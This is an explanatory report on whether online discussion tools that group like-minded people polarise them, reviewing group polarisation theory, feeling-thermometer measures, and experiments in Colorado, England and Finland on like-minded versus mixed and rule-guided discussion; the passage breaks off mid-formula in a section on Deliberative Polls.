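# Do discussion tools that group like-minded people polarise them, and can design prevent it?

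## What these tools do and how polarisation is measured

Online discussion tools are websites and apps where people exchange opinions: social media feeds, group chats, comment sections, and the consultation platforms some governments use to ask citizens for their views. These tools now rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least the late 1990s, scholars have worried that such tools bring like-minded people together, and that people who talk mostly to others who share their views develop more extreme opinions and become more hostile to the other side. Researchers call both changes polarisation, but they are distinct and need different measures.

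The concern that discussion tools polarise people raises three separate questions. The first is whether a tool brings people together with others of similar opinion more often than chance would, a result researchers call opinion-based segregation. The second is whether discussion among like-minded people changes what they think or how they feel about their opponents. The third is whether a different design can weaken either effect.

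An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A psychologist who puts six conservatives in a discussion group can learn how they influence one another, but not how sorting happens, because the psychologist chose the group. An analyst who finds that a feed mostly shows people posts they agree with has learned about sorting, but not whether those posts changed anyone's opinions. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, note that some studies of one-sided exposure on social media found no polarising effect. A design that calms a one-hour conversation in an experiment may do little on a platform that people can leave whenever they like.

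### What AI does in a discussion

A chat app may use AI to suggest groups to join, and a consultation platform may use it to assign users to discussion rooms. Software that matches people on shared interests can end up also matching them on politics.

A discussion tool can also choose what its users see. Facebook, X and Reddit each use a ranking algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts in a feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these algorithms largely pick the items they predict will draw views, clicks and watch time. One of the team's alternative algorithms instead favoured posts that an AI rater expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. This is a form of bridging, which means favouring content that opposing sides both approve of, or whose wording is likely to ease division.

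Some newer tools help members word their messages. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write, classify and summarise messages, can read a group chat and suggest several replies for a member to send or edit. If those replies make members more outspoken, people who disagree may leave for another group. That movement would show up in stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of connected people, measured on a scale from -1 to 1.

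Finally, AI can summarise or mediate. An LLM can condense several thousand comments on a housing plan into an opinion overview, a summary or map that shows participants the range of positions and where they stand in it. To mediate, it can draft a statement that both supporters and opponents might sign.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether because they chose it, their friends happen to agree with them, or an algorithm arranged it. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that an algorithm produces by selecting what a person sees. A Labour supporter who joins a Labour discussion group has entered an echo chamber but not a filter bubble. The same person would be in a filter bubble if they followed a mixture of accounts and the software showed them only the Labour ones.

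The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein did much to spread the older idea, the echo chamber. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he warned about what happens when people hear "echoes of their own voices". *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from his 2001 book *Republic.com*, argues that the internet makes it easy to find like-minded people and shut out everyone else. Its examples are mostly of people's own choices, such as conservatives visiting conservative websites. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser shifted attention to the software that search engines and social networks use to personalise what each user sees, often without the user noticing. The difference matters for remedies, since a new ranking algorithm might remove a filter bubble without changing an echo chamber that people chose for themselves.

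Sunstein did not think all like-minded groups were harmful. Members of low-status groups often say little in mixed groups and can work out their views better among themselves. Such discussion contributed to the antislavery and civil rights movements, both extreme in their day. He saw the serious danger in near-total insulation from other views. Evidence that a group became more extreme is therefore not enough to show that the discussion did harm.

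### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarisation occurs when a like-minded group moves, after discussion, towards a more extreme version of the view it started with. Here, a like-minded group is one whose members start on the same side of an issue or support the same party. A mixed group has members from both sides.

Psychologists found the effect while studying risk. In experiments from the early 1960s that Sunstein recounts, J.A.F. Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management twelve problems. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to say how likely the company must be to prove sound for the move to be justified. They answered alone, agreed on a unanimous group answer, and then answered privately again. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their members typically had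 beforehand. Of the private opinions, 39% moved towards risk, 16% moved towards caution, and 45% did not change.

That looked like evidence that groups make people reckless, but in later experiments groups became more cautious about some decisions, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In both cases, groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and those that leaned more strongly moved more. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, counts hundreds of studies with the same pattern, from more than a dozen countries.

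Simple conformity cannot explain this, because members who only conformed to one another would converge on the group's average without shifting it. Psychologists have two main explanations for why the average shifts.

The persuasive-arguments explanation is that people's views shift because of the new arguments they hear. Suppose six people lean against gun control, and each can think of three arguments against it and one in favour, all different. If everyone shares their arguments, each person hears fifteen new ones against gun control and five new ones for it. The ratio is still three to one, but everyone now has many more reasons for their original view, even though nobody has lied or ignored anything. In practice, the arguments for gun control are also likely to be weaker, because nobody present believes in them.

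Social comparison can polarise a group because people care how they look relative to others. Before a discussion, a member may think she opposes gun control more firmly than most, but then she hears the others and finds that she is about average. To get back to the position she thought she held, she states a stronger view. Others who made the same discovery do the same, so the group's average view shifts further against gun control. People only need to see where others stand, without hearing any arguments, so this process could also affect someone who silently scrolls through a feed.

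Researchers have argued over how much persuasive arguments and social comparison each contribute to polarisation. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that persuasive arguments alone are an adequate explanation, against critics who thought that comparison causes the shift and arguments only make it easier. Sunstein thinks massive evidence supports both explanations. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a case that could distinguish them, a group split into two camps of similar size. Social comparison implies that the camps should move further apart, while persuasive-arguments theory predicts the opposite. Two studies in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) support the idea that people also become more extreme partly by repeating their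 own opinion.

These explanations suggest different fixes. If people polarise because they hear mostly arguments for one side, a tool could supply the missing ones. If they polarise because they compare themselves with other members, the tool might do better to hide members' positions or show how opinion is distributed in the wider public. If repeating a view contributes to polarisation, a chat that repeatedly prompts people to restate theirs would be a poor design even with balanced information.

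Group polarisation also has limits. Sunstein used votes in US federal appeals courts as a natural experiment, because the courts assign judges to three-member panels at random. Across the kinds of case in which Democratic and Republican appointees vote differently, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often. The gap was 34 points between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels. But the make-up of the panel had no effect in cases on abortion, capital punishment and national security, apparently because the judges' convictions were too strong for colleagues to shift.

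### Why hostility might grow as well

Group polarisation concerns opinions, but people can also come to dislike their opponents more without changing their opinions. Two further explanations are relevant to this growing dislike.

Conformity helps explain feelings about parties more than it helped explain opinions. Hobolt and colleagues explain that groups reward members who voice the majority's attitude, and they expect similar processes to shape feelings about parties. In a group of one party's supporters, a joke about the other party wins approval, while praise for it may not. Solomon Asch's classic experiments suggest how strong such pressure can be. He asked people to match lines by length, a task on which they normally erred less than 1% of the time. When the rest of the group, who were all in on the experiment, gave a plainly wrong answer, people erred 36.8% of the time. A single ally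 who answered correctly cut the errors by three-quarters, and people who could answer in private erred far less. Judging lines is very different from judging parties, but these results suggest that one dissenter, or a private way to respond, could considerably reduce the pressure to conform.

The contact explanation is that like-minded groups polarise because their members do not meet people from the other side. Under favourable conditions, such meetings tend to reduce prejudice, partly because people practise seeing things from the other group's perspective. But contact does not always help. Hobolt and colleagues cite an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which video conversations between supporters of opposing parties reduced hostility when the pair talked about their perfect day, but not when they discussed the parties' strengths and flaws.

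### Measuring opinions and feelings

Issue polarisation is the distance between two sides' opinions on a policy question. If supporters of two parties rate a carbon tax from 0 to 10 and their averages are 3 and 7, the distance is 4. If supporters then discuss the tax only with others from their own party and the averages move to 2 and 8, both groups have undergone group polarisation and issue polarisation has risen to 6.

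Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own side and coldness towards the other. It often accompanies disagreement about policy, but people with almost identical views on taxes can still think each other untrustworthy because they support different parties.

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), where 50 is neutral. They subtract a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* gives averages from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. In 1978 partisans rated their own party at 70.7 and the other at 48.0, a gap of 22.7 points. In 2024 the figures were 70.1 and 20.6, a gap of 49.5. Ratings of people's own party hardly changed, so all of the growth in the gap came from colder ratings of the other party.

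Part of that change comes from how people take the survey. In Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), people who filled in the form themselves rated the other party roughly 6 to 8 points lower than those who spoke to an interviewer. People seem to soften their answers when someone is listening. Among those who spoke to an interviewer, the average fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, which is smaller than the fall to 20.6 but still very large.

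The scale also has limits. A rating of 26 indicates coolness, and Good Authority cautions against interpreting it as hatred. Many respondents may be thinking of party leaders rather than neighbours who support the other party. And if the parties have moved apart, a cooler view of the other one may be rational.

### Judging the size of an effect

Three research terms come up often in this field. Random assignment means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets, so the groups start out alike and any later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Preregistration means that researchers publicly record their questions and planned analysis before they see the results, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on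 different scales.

A British survey by Hobolt and colleagues shows why random assignment matters. Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative had a thermometer gap more than 20 points wider than Conservatives with an even mixture of friends. One-sided company may have made them hostile, hostile people may choose one-sided company, or people on the other side may avoid them. We can't tell which from the survey.

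Comparing an effect with the long-term US trend gives a sense of its size. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, puts the US gap at 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. (Its figures leave out people who name a party only when pressed, which probably explains why they are higher than Arizona's.) The rise of 28.9 points is 1.08 times the 1978 standard deviation of 26.7 points. A straight line fitted to all seventeen of the paper's US surveys rises by 5.6 points a decade, or about 0.6 points a year, the figure that Stray and colleagues also use. At that rate, a design that narrows the gap by 3 points reverses about five years of growth.

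The measure of affective polarisation comes from American research and does not identify what causes polarisation. Of the twelve countries that Boxell and colleagues studied, six saw affective polarisation rise and six saw it fall, including Germany, where it fell by 3.7 points a decade. Growth in online news use had a weak or even negative association with growth in polarisation. This makes it hard to blame the internet alone, though a comparison of twelve countries cannot rule out an effect of particular tools.

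The other useful comparison is with the usual effect of deliberate attempts to reduce hostility. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) pooled the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies in a meta-analysis. The treatments, mostly one-off, included correcting people's false beliefs about the other party, conversations with opponents, and calls for civility from party leaders. The average shift was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Rovine, in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, an account from Lelkes's university, specifies that this shift is in feelings towards the other party. It therefore equals a change in the thermometer gap only if people's ratings of their own party stay the same.

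On that assumption, an effect of 5.4 points would cancel nine years of the American trend, but three-quarters of it disappeared within a week, leaving about 1.4 points, and almost nothing remained after two weeks. Holliday and colleagues also ran two large experiments of their own, one with 3,500 people who received several treatments at once and another with more than 5,000 who received repeated treatments. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or more lasting change.

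Unlike most of these treatments, a discussion tool is something people may use every day. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could keep a better ranking algorithm running indefinitely, so the effect would not have to outlive the treatment. That is a fair point, but repeat doses have had disappointing results, which is a reason to want measurements over months before believing that any particular design keeps working.

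## Free discussion among people of one side: experiments in Colorado and England

Much of the early evidence for group polarisation came from students weighing imaginary risks. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested for it on live political issues, with 63 citizens of two Colorado cities. Boulder is mostly liberal and Colorado Springs mostly conservative, and the researchers screened participants to match their city's political leaning. They then put participants into small groups with others from their own city.

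The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action (preferences for disadvantaged groups in jobs and university places) and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person first gave an opinion privately. The group then talked and tried to agree on a joint answer, and afterwards everyone answered privately again.

After discussion, the Boulder groups were more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative. People in Colorado Springs went from roughly neutral on the climate treaty to strongly opposed, while people in Boulder, who already supported it, came to support it more. On affirmative action, mild support in Boulder became strong, and firm opposition in Colorado Springs grew stronger.

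Discussion also reduced disagreement within the groups. Many groups had started with a fair amount, and about fifteen minutes of talk removed much of it, even from the private answers. The instruction to find a joint answer probably contributed, since it gave people a reason to settle their differences. But compromise alone can't explain why opinions became more extreme.

The main gap in the design is that no group included people from both Boulder and Colorado Springs. Hobolt and colleagues count it among the experiments that took place entirely in echo chambers. Talking about civil unions for 15 minutes may make people's views firmer whoever they talk to, in which case like-minded company was not the cause. Or a mixed group might have split into two camps that moved apart. The sample was also small, with 63 people in about ten groups. Because group members influence one another, their answers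 provide less evidence than those of 63 people answering separately. The questions were about policies, so the results don't show whether people came to dislike the other side more.

### The English experiment

Hobolt and colleagues included mixed groups and measured feelings as well as opinions. In the autumn of 2021 they advertised on Facebook for people in England who supported Labour or the Conservatives, and 724 of them filled in a survey and then joined a session on Zoom. They watched a short video about the Conservative government's New Plan for Immigration, which aimed to remove more asylum seekers who arrived illegally and to restrict benefits for those who stayed. Most then discussed the plan for about 30 minutes in one of 86 groups of six to eight people.

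A facilitator asked each member for a brief opinion, then spoke only to keep the conversation going. Five of the six facilitators came from outside the research team and did not know the purpose of the experiment. When the discussion ended, the facilitator posted a link to a second survey with the same questions about the plan and the parties.

Hobolt and colleagues assigned participants to like-minded or mixed groups at random, or close to it. For about half the participants, they made all the groups in a session like-minded or all of them mixed, with equal odds. For the rest, they went down an alphabetical list of first names. Most mixed groups had four supporters of each party. The organisers did not tell participants about this arrangement, but in like-minded groups 94% of Labour supporters and 77% of Conservatives thought most of the group voted the same way, compared with about 20%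 in mixed groups.

Before the discussions, Conservatives rated the plan 7.8 on average and Labour supporters 2.2, on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), which left little room for either to become more extreme. Both still became more extreme after like-minded discussion. Compared with supporters of the same party in mixed groups, Conservatives were 0.54 points more favourable and Labour supporters 0.65 points less favourable. The gap between the parties was therefore about 1.2 points wider than after mixed discussion.

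The unadjusted averages show a slightly smaller contrast. The distance between the parties on immigration grew by 0.83 points in like-minded groups and shrank by a negligible 0.05 in mixed groups.

The organisers sent 66 participants straight from the video to the second survey because the number of people at their sessions didn't divide evenly into groups. These participants provide another comparison. The table gives the change in each measure relative to the change in mixed groups.

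| Measure | Like-minded discussion | No discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives' support for the plan (0 to 10) | +0.54 | −0.15 |
| Labour supporters' support for the plan (0 to 10) | −0.65 | +0.24 |
| Thermometer gap between own and other party (−100 to +100) | +4.52 | +1.06 |

The opinions of people who did not discuss the plan were much closer to those of the mixed groups than to those of the like-minded groups. This supports the idea that like-minded discussion made people's opinions more extreme, though only 20 of the 66 were Conservatives, so the figures in the right-hand column are rough.

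### Where the five points came from

Affective polarisation was about 5 points higher after like-minded discussion than after mixed discussion, or a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation. (The 4.52 in the table is one estimate, and other methods give slightly more.) The difference is modest compared with the initial gap of 57 or 58 points between participants' ratings of the two parties, but it came from half an hour of conversation.

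Roughly three-fifths of the 5-point difference that Hobolt and colleagues found came from the mixed groups, where the gap fell by 3.2 points. In like-minded groups the gap rose by 1.97 points, and only that rise can be read as harm done by the echo chamber.

The before-and-after changes also include the effects of the video, that week's news and answering the same questions twice. The people who did not discuss the plan experienced all of these too, so they provide a useful comparison. Relative to where it began, their gap ended up about 1 point higher than in the mixed groups and about 3.5 points lower than in the like-minded groups. By this comparison, discussion among like-minded people accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of group, which is the opposite of what the before-and-after figures suggest.

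Sixty-six people are too few to decide between the two readings. Given the margin of error that Hobolt and colleagues report, the true figure for those who did not discuss could be anywhere from about 4 points below the mixed groups to 6 points above them. The difference between the like-minded and mixed groups could therefore come entirely from harm done by the like-minded groups, entirely from good done by the mixed ones, or from some of each.

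The difference matters to platform designers. If like-minded talk makes people more hostile, breaking up such groups should help even if their members then do something unrelated. If the benefit comes from meeting opponents, breaking up the groups achieves little unless the members then talk to the other side.

The thermometer measured feelings about the parties. When the researchers asked about the parties' voters instead, the difference between like-minded and mixed groups was 1.48 points, well within the margin of error. If one ignores the first survey and compares only the final answers, the difference is 4.85 points, but some of it may have existed before anyone spoke. The small difference in feelings about voters fits poorly with the contact explanation, under which one would expect those feelings to change at least as much as feelings about parties.

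### Why mainly Labour supporters?

Labour and Conservative supporters moved apart on policy, but like-minded groups consistently affected feelings only among Labour supporters. Among Conservatives, the groups had no statistically significant effect on the thermometer gap, and Hobolt and colleagues found no sign of an effect on the other measures of attachment and hostility.

The two parties differ less on the thermometer than this suggests. Hobolt and colleagues estimate an effect of 3.3 points for Conservatives and 4.4 for Labour supporters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The like-minded groups also included fewer Conservatives (127, compared with 220 Labour supporters), which makes an effect among them harder to detect. There is better evidence of a party difference in answers to questions about whether each side's supporters are honest, intelligent, selfish or hypocritical.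 Like-minded discussion changed Labour supporters' answers significantly more than Conservatives' answers.

Labour participants identified more strongly with their party and had somewhat different personalities, scoring higher on neuroticism and openness, for example. The researchers found that neither difference explained the result, because strong and weak supporters responded to the groups in much the same way, as did people with different personalities.

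The remaining explanation was that Labour was in opposition. On this account, people take some of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so supporters of a losing party have more reason than supporters of the governing party to disparage the other side when talking among themselves. Hobolt and colleagues call this speculation. The discussion was also about a Conservative government's own bill, which may have given Labour supporters more to be angry about. Labour won power in July 2024, so repeating the experiment now would be a decent test. If being in opposition causes the difference, the effect should be stronger among Conservatives.

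### Conversations across party lines

Hostility eased in the mixed groups, which is a little surprising because they had spent half an hour discussing one of the most divisive subjects in British politics. Two American experiments suggest that conversations with opponents work better on less divisive subjects.

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first study, 478 people talked for about twelve minutes about their perfect day. The software told only some of them that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 points more warmly afterwards than those who didn't. Since both groups had the same kind of conversation, this is the effect of knowing that a pleasant stranger is an opponent.

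The second study, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversation again made people warmer towards the other side, while the political conversations had no significant effect. The difference between the effects of the perfect-day and political conversations was statistically significant, which is good evidence that the topic mattered.

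Conversations went better when people criticised the other party than when they praised their own. Those who discussed the other party's flaws talked for nearly 18 minutes, about four minutes longer than people in the other conversations, and were more likely to say afterwards that talking across party lines was important. Santoro and Broockman listened to some of the recordings and heard many people agree with criticisms of their own party. Pairs who took turns explaining what was good about their parties felt less listened to.

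The two experiments make different comparisons, so the political conversations did not necessarily have a worse result than the English mixed groups. The 5-point difference in England is between people who talked to opponents and people who talked to their own side. Compared with people who had no discussion, the English mixed groups showed no clear improvement either. Both results are compatible with the view that arguing about politics with opponents does little to reduce hostility, and that discussing politics only with friends is worse.

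The topics differed too. Santoro and Broockman chose the parties' merits as a topic because it was the only one on which they could be sure each pair disagreed. People who vote differently often agree about particular policies. The English groups discussed a particular policy, and more than a third of the people in mixed groups said they agreed with most of the others in their group.

Levendusky and Stecula (2021), in *We Need to Talk*, ran the other American experiment in person. They recruited 553 people around Philadelphia and had them read a short article and discuss it for about fifteen minutes in groups of four to six. Mixed groups read that Democrats and Republicans agree on more than people think. Like-minded groups read that the divide between the parties was widening. A control group, also mixed, read about beach holidays in New Jersey.

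According to *We Need to Talk*, the mixed political groups ended up less hostile than both the like-minded groups and the control group. In *Talking across the political aisle isn’t a cure-all*, an article for general readers, Stecuła and Levendusky put the reduction in hostility at almost 20%. Some of the reduction remained a week later, although only 35% of participants answered the follow-up survey. Strong partisans, presumably the people one would most like to reach, mostly did not change.

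This experiment can't show that the topic made the difference, because the article and the make-up of the group changed together. The mixed groups may have warmed to the other side because they met opponents, read something encouraging, or both. Levendusky and Stecula's like-minded groups are more useful here. They read an article about a growing divide and discussed it only with their own side, yet ended up no more hostile than people who had talked about the beach in mixed groups. That fits the interpretation of the English results in which mixed discussion helps more than like-minded discussion harms. But this is only one experiment, and its groups talked for half as long as the English ones.

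Rossiter and Carlson, two American political scientists, give the topic less weight. They read the experiments as evidence that conversations between opponents can reduce hostility across different topics and settings. The English mixed groups give this view some support, if one trusts the before-and-after fall of 3.2 points. Santoro and Broockman's second study is still the most direct test, because it held the setting constant and changed the topic, which made a large difference. But its political prompts asked people to talk about their parties, and that may have been more of a problem than disagreement itself.

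### From half an hour to a lasting group

The English experiment shows that a group's political makeup can change what its members think and feel within half an hour, with no ranking algorithm and hardly any intervention from the facilitator. Members of an online group may talk every day for years, and it isn't obvious how to extrapolate from the experiment to such groups.

The researchers took their second and last measurement straight after the discussion, so nobody knows how long the 5-point change lasted. Such changes can fade. When Santoro and Broockman surveyed their first set of participants again after three months, the 9-point improvement had disappeared. But CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, an account of research from a European alliance of universities, describes a conversation between opponents that reduced affective polarisation for at least three months.

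Online groups also hold discussions repeatedly, but it is not clear whether each one adds to the effect of the last. If people become more extreme because they hear new arguments, much of the change should come early, before the group runs out of them. If they are trying to keep up with one another, the change could continue for much longer. A single session can't distinguish these possibilities. Friends and social media feeds may also have produced most of the effect before participants joined the Zoom call.

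The people who took part in England were also more likely to have degrees than their parties' supporters in general, and they discussed politics with friends far more often. Among participants, 79% of Labour supporters and 62% of Conservatives had degrees, compared with 47% and 35% of all the parties' supporters. Participants may be more like the people who write most of the posts in a political group than the many who only read them.

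The English participants did not choose their groups, and they received £20 for staying to the end and completing the survey. Members of an online group, however, can leave if they find the conversation too extreme. The average opinion of those who remain will then be more extreme, even if none of them has changed their mind.

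## Like-minded groups with rules and a facilitator: experiments in Finland

The groups in Colorado and England talked more or less as they pleased. Professional organisers of citizen discussions usually hand out balanced information, set rules and provide a trained moderator. Political scientists call this kind of structured discussion deliberation, and a group of Finnish researchers has tested whether it stops like-minded people from becoming more extreme.

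Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, describe an experiment on immigration held in spring 2012. They surveyed adults in the Turku region and combined 14 questions into a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). They left out people near the middle and ended up with 86 opponents of immigration and 121 supporters. Within each side, they assigned people at random to like-minded or mixed groups. This produced five like-minded groups of opponents, ten of supporters, and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. They did not tell participants how the groups were formed.

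Each participant came for one day, which began with a short quiz on immigration and politics, followed by a slide show of basic facts, such as how many immigrants Finland had and how they obtained residence permits. The organisers left out politically contentious material, including statistics on crime and unemployment. In each group a moderator then read out written rules on respecting other opinions, giving reasons for one's own and staying open to other points of view. Every member proposed a theme, and the group chose which ones to discuss. The moderator stepped in only if someone dominated, withdrew or became disrespectful, or if the conversation dried up. After four hours, including lunch, everyone answered the 14 questions again.

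Opponents of immigration who spent a day in like-minded groups still became more permissive, by 0.67 points. Those in mixed groups moved 1.80 points in the same direction. Supporters moved 0.29 points further in favour in like-minded groups and hardly changed in mixed groups. Grönlund and colleagues concluded that deliberative norms curb group polarisation.

### The people who only filled in surveys

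Another 369 volunteers answered the questions twice without attending. The opponents among them became 0.49 points more permissive and the supporters 0.51 points less permissive. A fair test of the discussions has to subtract this movement towards the middle. In the table, a positive number means a move in favour of immigration.

| Participants | Change after discussion | Change relative to people who did not attend |
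|---|---|---|
| Opponents, like-minded groups | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| Opponents, mixed groups | +1.80 | +1.31 |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters, mixed groups | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Most of the opponents' movement in like-minded groups disappears, and the remaining 0.18 points could easily be chance. They still did not become more opposed to immigration, so the finding of "no polarisation" holds for them. It does not hold for the supporters, whose shift towards their own extreme is almost three times as large as it first looked. A rough calculation from the published significance levels puts that shift well beyond chance, although it does not account for the influence that group members have on one another.

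The results on issue polarisation also count against the headline. The distance between the two sides shrank by 0.38 points in like-minded groups, but by 1 point among people who stayed at home. Compared with no discussion, like-minded discussion left the sides 0.62 points further apart, and mixed discussion left them 0.86 points closer together. The difference between the two kinds of group is therefore about 1.5 points, or 11% of the scale. In England, where groups had a facilitator but no such rules, it was about 12%. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different questions in different countries, but it gives no sign that rules made group composition unimportant.

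All four figures in the right-hand column are positive, which suggests that something about the day made people more favourable to immigration whoever they sat with. Sanders, in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, found the same shift at a three-day event in 2009 for citizens from across the European Union, where participants became more liberal on immigration than a control group did. A general shift like this could hide ordinary group polarisation. If discussion in like-minded groups moved everyone about 0.5 points in the permissive direction, then supporters and opponents each moved 0.3 points towards their own extreme relative to that shift.

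The facts in the slide show probably did not cause the drift. Participants' scores on questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, but those who learned more did not change their opinions more. Grönlund and colleagues suggest instead that arguments based on prejudice do badly when people have to justify them. They also found that opponents who had an immigrant in their group moved about 0.8 points further than other opponents. This fits the contact explanation, but only 28 opponents were in such groups.

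### Drift, dropout and politeness

The half-point movement among people who stayed at home may be regression to the mean. People's survey answers vary a little from day to day. If researchers select people who gave strong answers, they include some whose answers were stronger than usual that day, and those people will tend to look more moderate the next time. This would pull both sides towards the middle, as happened here. Being asked about immigration might also have led people to think more about it and change their opinions, which would be a real change but not an effect of discussion.

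Comparing participants with people who did not attend removes most, but not all, of this problem. By chance, opponents in like-minded groups started out milder, at 5.05, compared with 4.33 in mixed groups and 4.21 among those who did not attend. They would probably drift less, so the discussions' effect on them may have been slightly larger than 0.18 points.

The researchers also checked whether moderate opponents accounted for the change, and found that the strongest opponents had moved furthest, by more than 1.2 points in like-minded groups. Regression to the mean could also produce this pattern, because it affects the most extreme answers most. But it can't explain why the milder supporters of immigration moved 0.67 points away from the middle, which looks like real group polarisation.

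Dropout was a bigger problem among opponents. The organisers invited 183 people from each side, and 97 opponents failed to turn up, compared with 62 supporters. The missing opponents were more strongly opposed, averaging about 4.0 on the scale, against 4.7 for those who came. We therefore learn least about the strongest opponents, the group that would most interest a designer worried about polarisation. The experiment also had only five like-minded groups of opponents instead of the planned eight. And the opponents who were willing to spend a Saturday or Sunday discussing immigration at a university may have been more open-minded to begin with.

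Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, may also have affected the results. After hours of hearing about respect and openness, an opponent of immigration might tone down a survey answer without changing their mind. The surveys were anonymous, which makes this less likely. Better evidence comes from a follow-up three weeks later, by which time opponents from like-minded groups had moved another 0.42 points in the permissive direction. If they had only been polite on the day, they would probably have moved back. But the people who had not attended did not answer the follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the later movement would have happened anyway.

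### Taking the rules away

Every group in the immigration experiment had rules and a moderator, so the experiment can't show what difference they made. In November 2014, several of the same researchers ran an experiment that could. The subject was Swedish, an official language of Finland and the mother tongue of about 5% of the population. Finnish-speaking pupils have to study Swedish at school, but many Finnish speakers want to make studying it optional.

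Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"), analysed the answers of 187 Finnish speakers, who all joined like-minded groups. They again excluded people with middling views. Everyone received a neutral information pack and talked for two hours, either in person or by webcam. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups with or without deliberative rules. In the groups without rules, the moderator only watched.

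The rules asked people to:

- let everyone take part equally
- accept that there are no right or wrong opinions on the matter
- try to give reasons for their views
- treat one another with respect and be open to other opinions, including those held elsewhere in society
- try to see things from other people's positions

The table shows how opinions changed, again on a scale from 0 to 14. A positive number means that people became more favourable to Swedish.

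| Participants | With rules and a moderator | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of Swedish's status | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish's status | −0.03 | +0.37 |

Without rules, both sides moved towards their own extreme and the distance between them grew by 0.62 points, whereas with rules it shrank by 0.35 points. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund also conclude from the language experiment that free discussion polarised like-minded groups and that deliberative norms prevented this.

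This is a much better test of the rules than the immigration experiment, because the two kinds of group differed in little else. Regression to the mean should have affected both equally. A general drift towards one side of the issue can't explain the result either, since the rules made critics more favourable to Swedish and supporters less favourable than they would otherwise have been.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Lindell and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction, and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. By the ordinary two-sided standard, the effect of the rules would be statistically significant for both camps combined but not for either camp separately. The critics' move of −0.25 in groups without rules could be due to chance even by the lenient test. The tests also treat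 members of the same group as if they had formed their opinions independently, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The results are decent evidence that the rules helped, but weak evidence of how much.

It's also unclear whether the rules prevented polarisation or only weakened it. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2021) report in *Disagreement and Deliberation* that the control group in the language experiment answered only one survey, so we can't measure how opinions would have changed without discussion. If people who stayed at home would have moved half a point towards the middle, as they did in the immigration experiment, then even the groups with rules became slightly more extreme than they would have been without discussion, by about 0.5 points among supporters and 0.2 among critics.

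The rules made a clear difference to opinions on compulsory Swedish lessons. Supporters of Swedish became more willing to make the lessons voluntary if their group had rules, and slightly less willing if it did not. This was the most topical of the 14 questions, because campaigners had gathered enough signatures to bring the matter before parliament. The result is encouraging because it suggests that rules may affect even opinions people have already thought about, though with 14 questions some differences will appear by chance.

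Lindell and colleagues pooled the webcam groups with those that met in person, so their figures do not show whether the rules work equally well online. Members of the online groups could also see and hear one another, unlike people typing in a chat. The experiment did not separate the effect of the rules from that of the moderator. A platform could display five rules at almost no cost, but moderating thousands of conversations would take a large staff or an AI moderator.

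The groups without rules became more extreme even though participants across the language experiment reported very little name-calling or provocation. Software that only removed abuse would have had almost nothing to remove from these conversations. *Disagreement and Deliberation* also reports no significant difference in satisfaction between groups with rules and groups without.

### How often do deliberating groups polarise?

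Deliberative Polls, a format that the American political scientist James Fishkin devised, provide evidence from many more discussions. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and divide it at random into small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing material, talk with light moderation, question panels of experts, and answer confidential questionnaires before and after.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper that Fishkin co-wrote, pooled 21 of these events with 372 groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. For each one, the researchers placed the group's average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

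polarisation = (average after − average before) × S,

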